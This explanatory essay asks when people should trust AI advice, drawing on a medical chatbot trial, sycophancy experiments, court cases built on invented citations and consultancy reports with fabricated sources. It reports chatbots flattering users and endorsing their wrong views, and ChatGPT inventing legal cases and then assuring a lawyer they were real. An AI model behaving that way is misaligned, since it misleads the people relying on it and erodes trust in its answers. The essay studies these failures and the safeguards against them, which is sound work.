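Trusting a fluent answer is often reasonable when the speaker is a person. Someone who doesn't know how a visa rule works usually hesitates, stays vague or stops after a sentence, because it is hard to invent a detailed and consistent account on the spot. How much a listener learns from fluency depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

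odds after a fluent answer = odds before × P(fluent if right) / P(fluent if wrong)

Suppose, with invented figures, that people speak fluently in 90% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. A listener who thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 75% if the answer is fluent. If a model writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones, the same listener should raise it only to 50.5%.

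Learning theory gives a reason to expect the second pattern, since a model can thoroughly learn an immigration lawyer's style while barely learning this year's cost limit.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two further causes but tested neither. People prefer detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may teach models to write convincingly whether or not they have good grounds. A model may also choose an answer first and then generate text to fit it, which would make the explanation sound more certain than the model's internal probability warrants.

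### When the public consults a chatbot

To use advice, a person has to describe the problem, judge the answer and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

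In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves as the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in at most 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

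Even when tested without users, the models were much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right response. That fits the view that good judgment takes more than facts, though the scoring was strict and counted a choice one step away from the doctors' answer as wrong.

The transcripts show where the relevant conditions dropped out:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
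|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

Accuracy had fallen 18 to 32 percentage points by the time the model made its suggestions, and it fell at least 31 more between those suggestions and the participant's answer.

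Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to explain the earlier loss. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the signs of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

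The later loss came from choosing among the model's suggestions. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34% of its suggestions were correct. Participants listed fewer conditions, and 39% of those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one, which explains part of the drop. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

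The trial took place in late 2024, and today's models are far stronger. They may also ask better questions, which would reduce the loss at the start. Better medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the models in the trial already had most of what they needed. Exam results also predicted users' success poorly. In several scenarios, a model got more than 80% of the related exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Results from simulated consultations, including those for Microsoft's diagnostic system, may therefore not carry over to the public.

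The engineer could miss important facts both when she describes her case and when she reads the reply. She doesn't know that the cost of her medicine matters to a visa officer, so she might not mention that it costs C$20,000 a year. If the chatbot listed the cost limit among six considerations, she might also overlook it, even though it is the only one that could decide her case.

### Advice that agrees with the user

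A chatbot can also earn trust through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse their views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

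In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends than those who got a non-flattering version. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher and trusted it 8–9% more. The two groups called their chatbots objective about equally often.

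The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment compared a biased supporter with a biased critic, so it can't show how either would differ from a fair adviser or no adviser.

A more moderate comparison also found a cost to disagreeing. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its correct answers on a test of common misconceptions. They then had about 400 people use the same versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email:

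| Instructions to the model | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from users |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | least respectful and satisfying, and less trustworthy than the default |
| None (the default) | 59.6% | no significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Agree even at the expense of the facts | 8.7% | no significant difference from the default |

These users had little chance to notice the differences in accuracy, because the accuracy test used other questions. They were rating the manner of a chatbot that disagreed with them more. The result still matters for trust, because people judge an adviser by the conversation they have, and these users did not favor the version that held on to correct answers. The versions did not differ significantly in the quality of the finished emails or in how often participants changed their opinions.

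*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison group that got no advice, which Cheng and colleagues did not have. In 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, 1,500 people said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to push them further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

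Participants apparently learned something from the advice despite its slant. Their choices moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts and, for questions with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number near that answer. These are correlations, but they suggest that slanted advice helps when it contains accurate facts. Facts can help with economic decisions of this kind, but in a quarrel the chatbot has only the user's account of what happened and no other facts with which to correct it.

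Whether people trust flattery more depends on the alternative. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred flattery to criticism, but Naveed and Fain found that it had no advantage over an ordinary model. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more flattering, users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary models already agree with people a good deal, so developers may gain little from more flattery, but they risk lower ratings if they make models disagree more.

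### Court arguments built on invented cases

The participants in these experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lawyers and litigants have relied on chatbots when much more was at stake, and the results are unusually well documented because courts publish the reasons for their decisions.

The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in Manhattan in 2023. Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued after the two-year time limit. His lawyers filed a brief citing earlier decisions that ChatGPT had made up, which seemed to show that a bankruptcy such as the airline's could pause the limit. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written.

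Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In a separate decision, he dismissed Mata's claim as too late.

The brief stated a rule, cited authorities for it and applied it to the facts, so it sounded competent. But its central claim depended on authorities that did not exist. A conclusion backed by an invented citation can still be right, because real cases may support the same rule. The judge can't tell from the brief whether they do, so even a correct argument gives no reason for trust until someone finds those cases.

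Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material of this kind. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two-thirds are from the United States, where court records are easier to search. Most involve people representing themselves, but some involve professionals. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in London based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026, citing the *Guardian*).

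The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as more rulings come to light, since many older cases seem to have entered the database late. It now includes 944 cases from before 2026, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gave its total as 690 in mid-December 2025.

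### Tools that search real law

Legal publishers sell AI research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. This should prevent most invented cases, but the tools still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claims. The tools tested are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the study shows that a system can cite real cases and still mislead. Retrieval also brought only uneven gains on the Polish law exam.

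Misdescribed cases are harder to notice than invented ones, because a reader can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer corrected a brief by taking the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in it.

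People can also skip checking an answer because they believe the tool has already checked it. Lawyers acting for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings had cited nonexistent authorities. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's legal database and verified citations itself. Her trust would have been reasonable if the tool had worked that way, so she was mistaken about how the answer was produced as well as about the answer itself.

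### A government report with invented sources

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, the report misspelled a federal judge's name, quoted her from paragraphs she never wrote, and cited academic papers that did not exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version and repaid part of the fee.

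The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. If so, they did not depend on the invented sources, for one of two very different reasons. The recommendations may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's own examination of the department's systems, in which case the advice was sound and the bibliography was careless. Or Deloitte may have reached them without much evidence and added references afterwards, in which case the report was a set of opinions that only looked researched. A reader with the original version could not have told which was true.

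The same newsletter reports that EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be invented, misattributed or broken, and that KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of 45 citations.

### What incident records leave out

Records like Charlotin's show that such failures happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI, and nobody has counted them. That number probably isn't constant. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing, a steady number of incidents would mean that the risk per filing is falling.

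The records also over-represent errors that are easy to check. Suppose chatbots supply 100 invented cases and 100 false descriptions of real cases, and courts catch 90 of the invented cases but only 10 of the false descriptions. Invented cases would then make up nine-tenths of the recorded errors, although both kinds were equally common. Charlotin's database fits this pattern. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) finds that fabricated citations are the most common error in it, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That ranking may reflect which errors models make most often, which errors courts catch most often, or both.

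Counts also depend on what the compilers include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) combines suspected and confirmed cases, and Charlotin's database includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Another tracker listed *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case with two fictitious citations, as an AI incident. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out that the lawyer had denied using generative AI to write the passage and that the court never established where the citations came from. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not need to settle whether AI was involved, because lawyers have to verify the authorities they cite either way.

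Courts are also unusual because the opposing side has a strong reason to check for errors. Nobody has a similar reason to check the engineer's advice. If a chatbot gave her the 2021 limit and she turned the job down, she might never find out that the advice was wrong, and no database would record the error.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The simplest safeguard is a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to make amends. The experiment doesn't rule out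 a small benefit, but it gives little evidence that warnings protect people.

People may learn to discount AI flattery more from experience than from a label. In the study by Conlon and Schwardmann, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after getting advice than less frequent users did. However, regular users may also differ from other people in ways that explain the result.

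The evidence for stated confidence is somewhat better. Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and readers adjusted their own confidence accordingly. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers were better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

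However, readers' own answers did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers could tell when an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. Outside an experiment, a reader who sees "I am not sure" can look the answer up, so this result probably understates the value of honest wording. That value also depends on the model's confidence being informative, which varies greatly between models.

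The evidence for providing links to sources is only indirect. None of these experiments tested whether people open links or make better decisions when they do. In the medical trial, Command R+ searched the web, but its users did no better than the control group. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested also cited sources for wrong answers. A link makes an answer easier to check, but if nobody opens it, it mostly makes the answer look better supported. A new court rule quoted by the UNC Law Library requires people who file documents to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Opening a link may be enough to confirm that a source exists, but the reader has to read the source to confirm that the citation is accurate.

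Asking a chatbot what would change its advice is a promising safeguard that still needs a proper trial. The closest evidence is the Severance experiment, in which a list of possible unknowns about the user reduced harmful advice. The question could help real people, who in the medical trial often didn't know which symptoms to mention. A chatbot that named the facts it was relying on would tell them. But it could also omit the decisive fact or invent one, and a flattering chatbot might name only facts that favor what the user already wants.

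Directly checking the facts a decision depends on has the strongest argument in its favor, though not the strongest experimental evidence. This exposed the invented cases in *Mata*, when the airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. It works however fluent or agreeable the chatbot's reply is, because the result doesn't depend on the reader's impression of the reply. The check has to use a source other than the chatbot, as Mata's lawyer discovered, and it can't settle questions that have no official answer, such as whether the engineer would be happy so far from her family.

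These last two safeguards work best together. The engineer could ask the chatbot which facts would reverse its recommendation, without saying which answer she hopes for. If it named the cost limit, she could check the current figure on the immigration department's page and ask her clinic what her treatment costs. If it named nothing she could look up, she would know its advice was too general to decide whether she should take this job.
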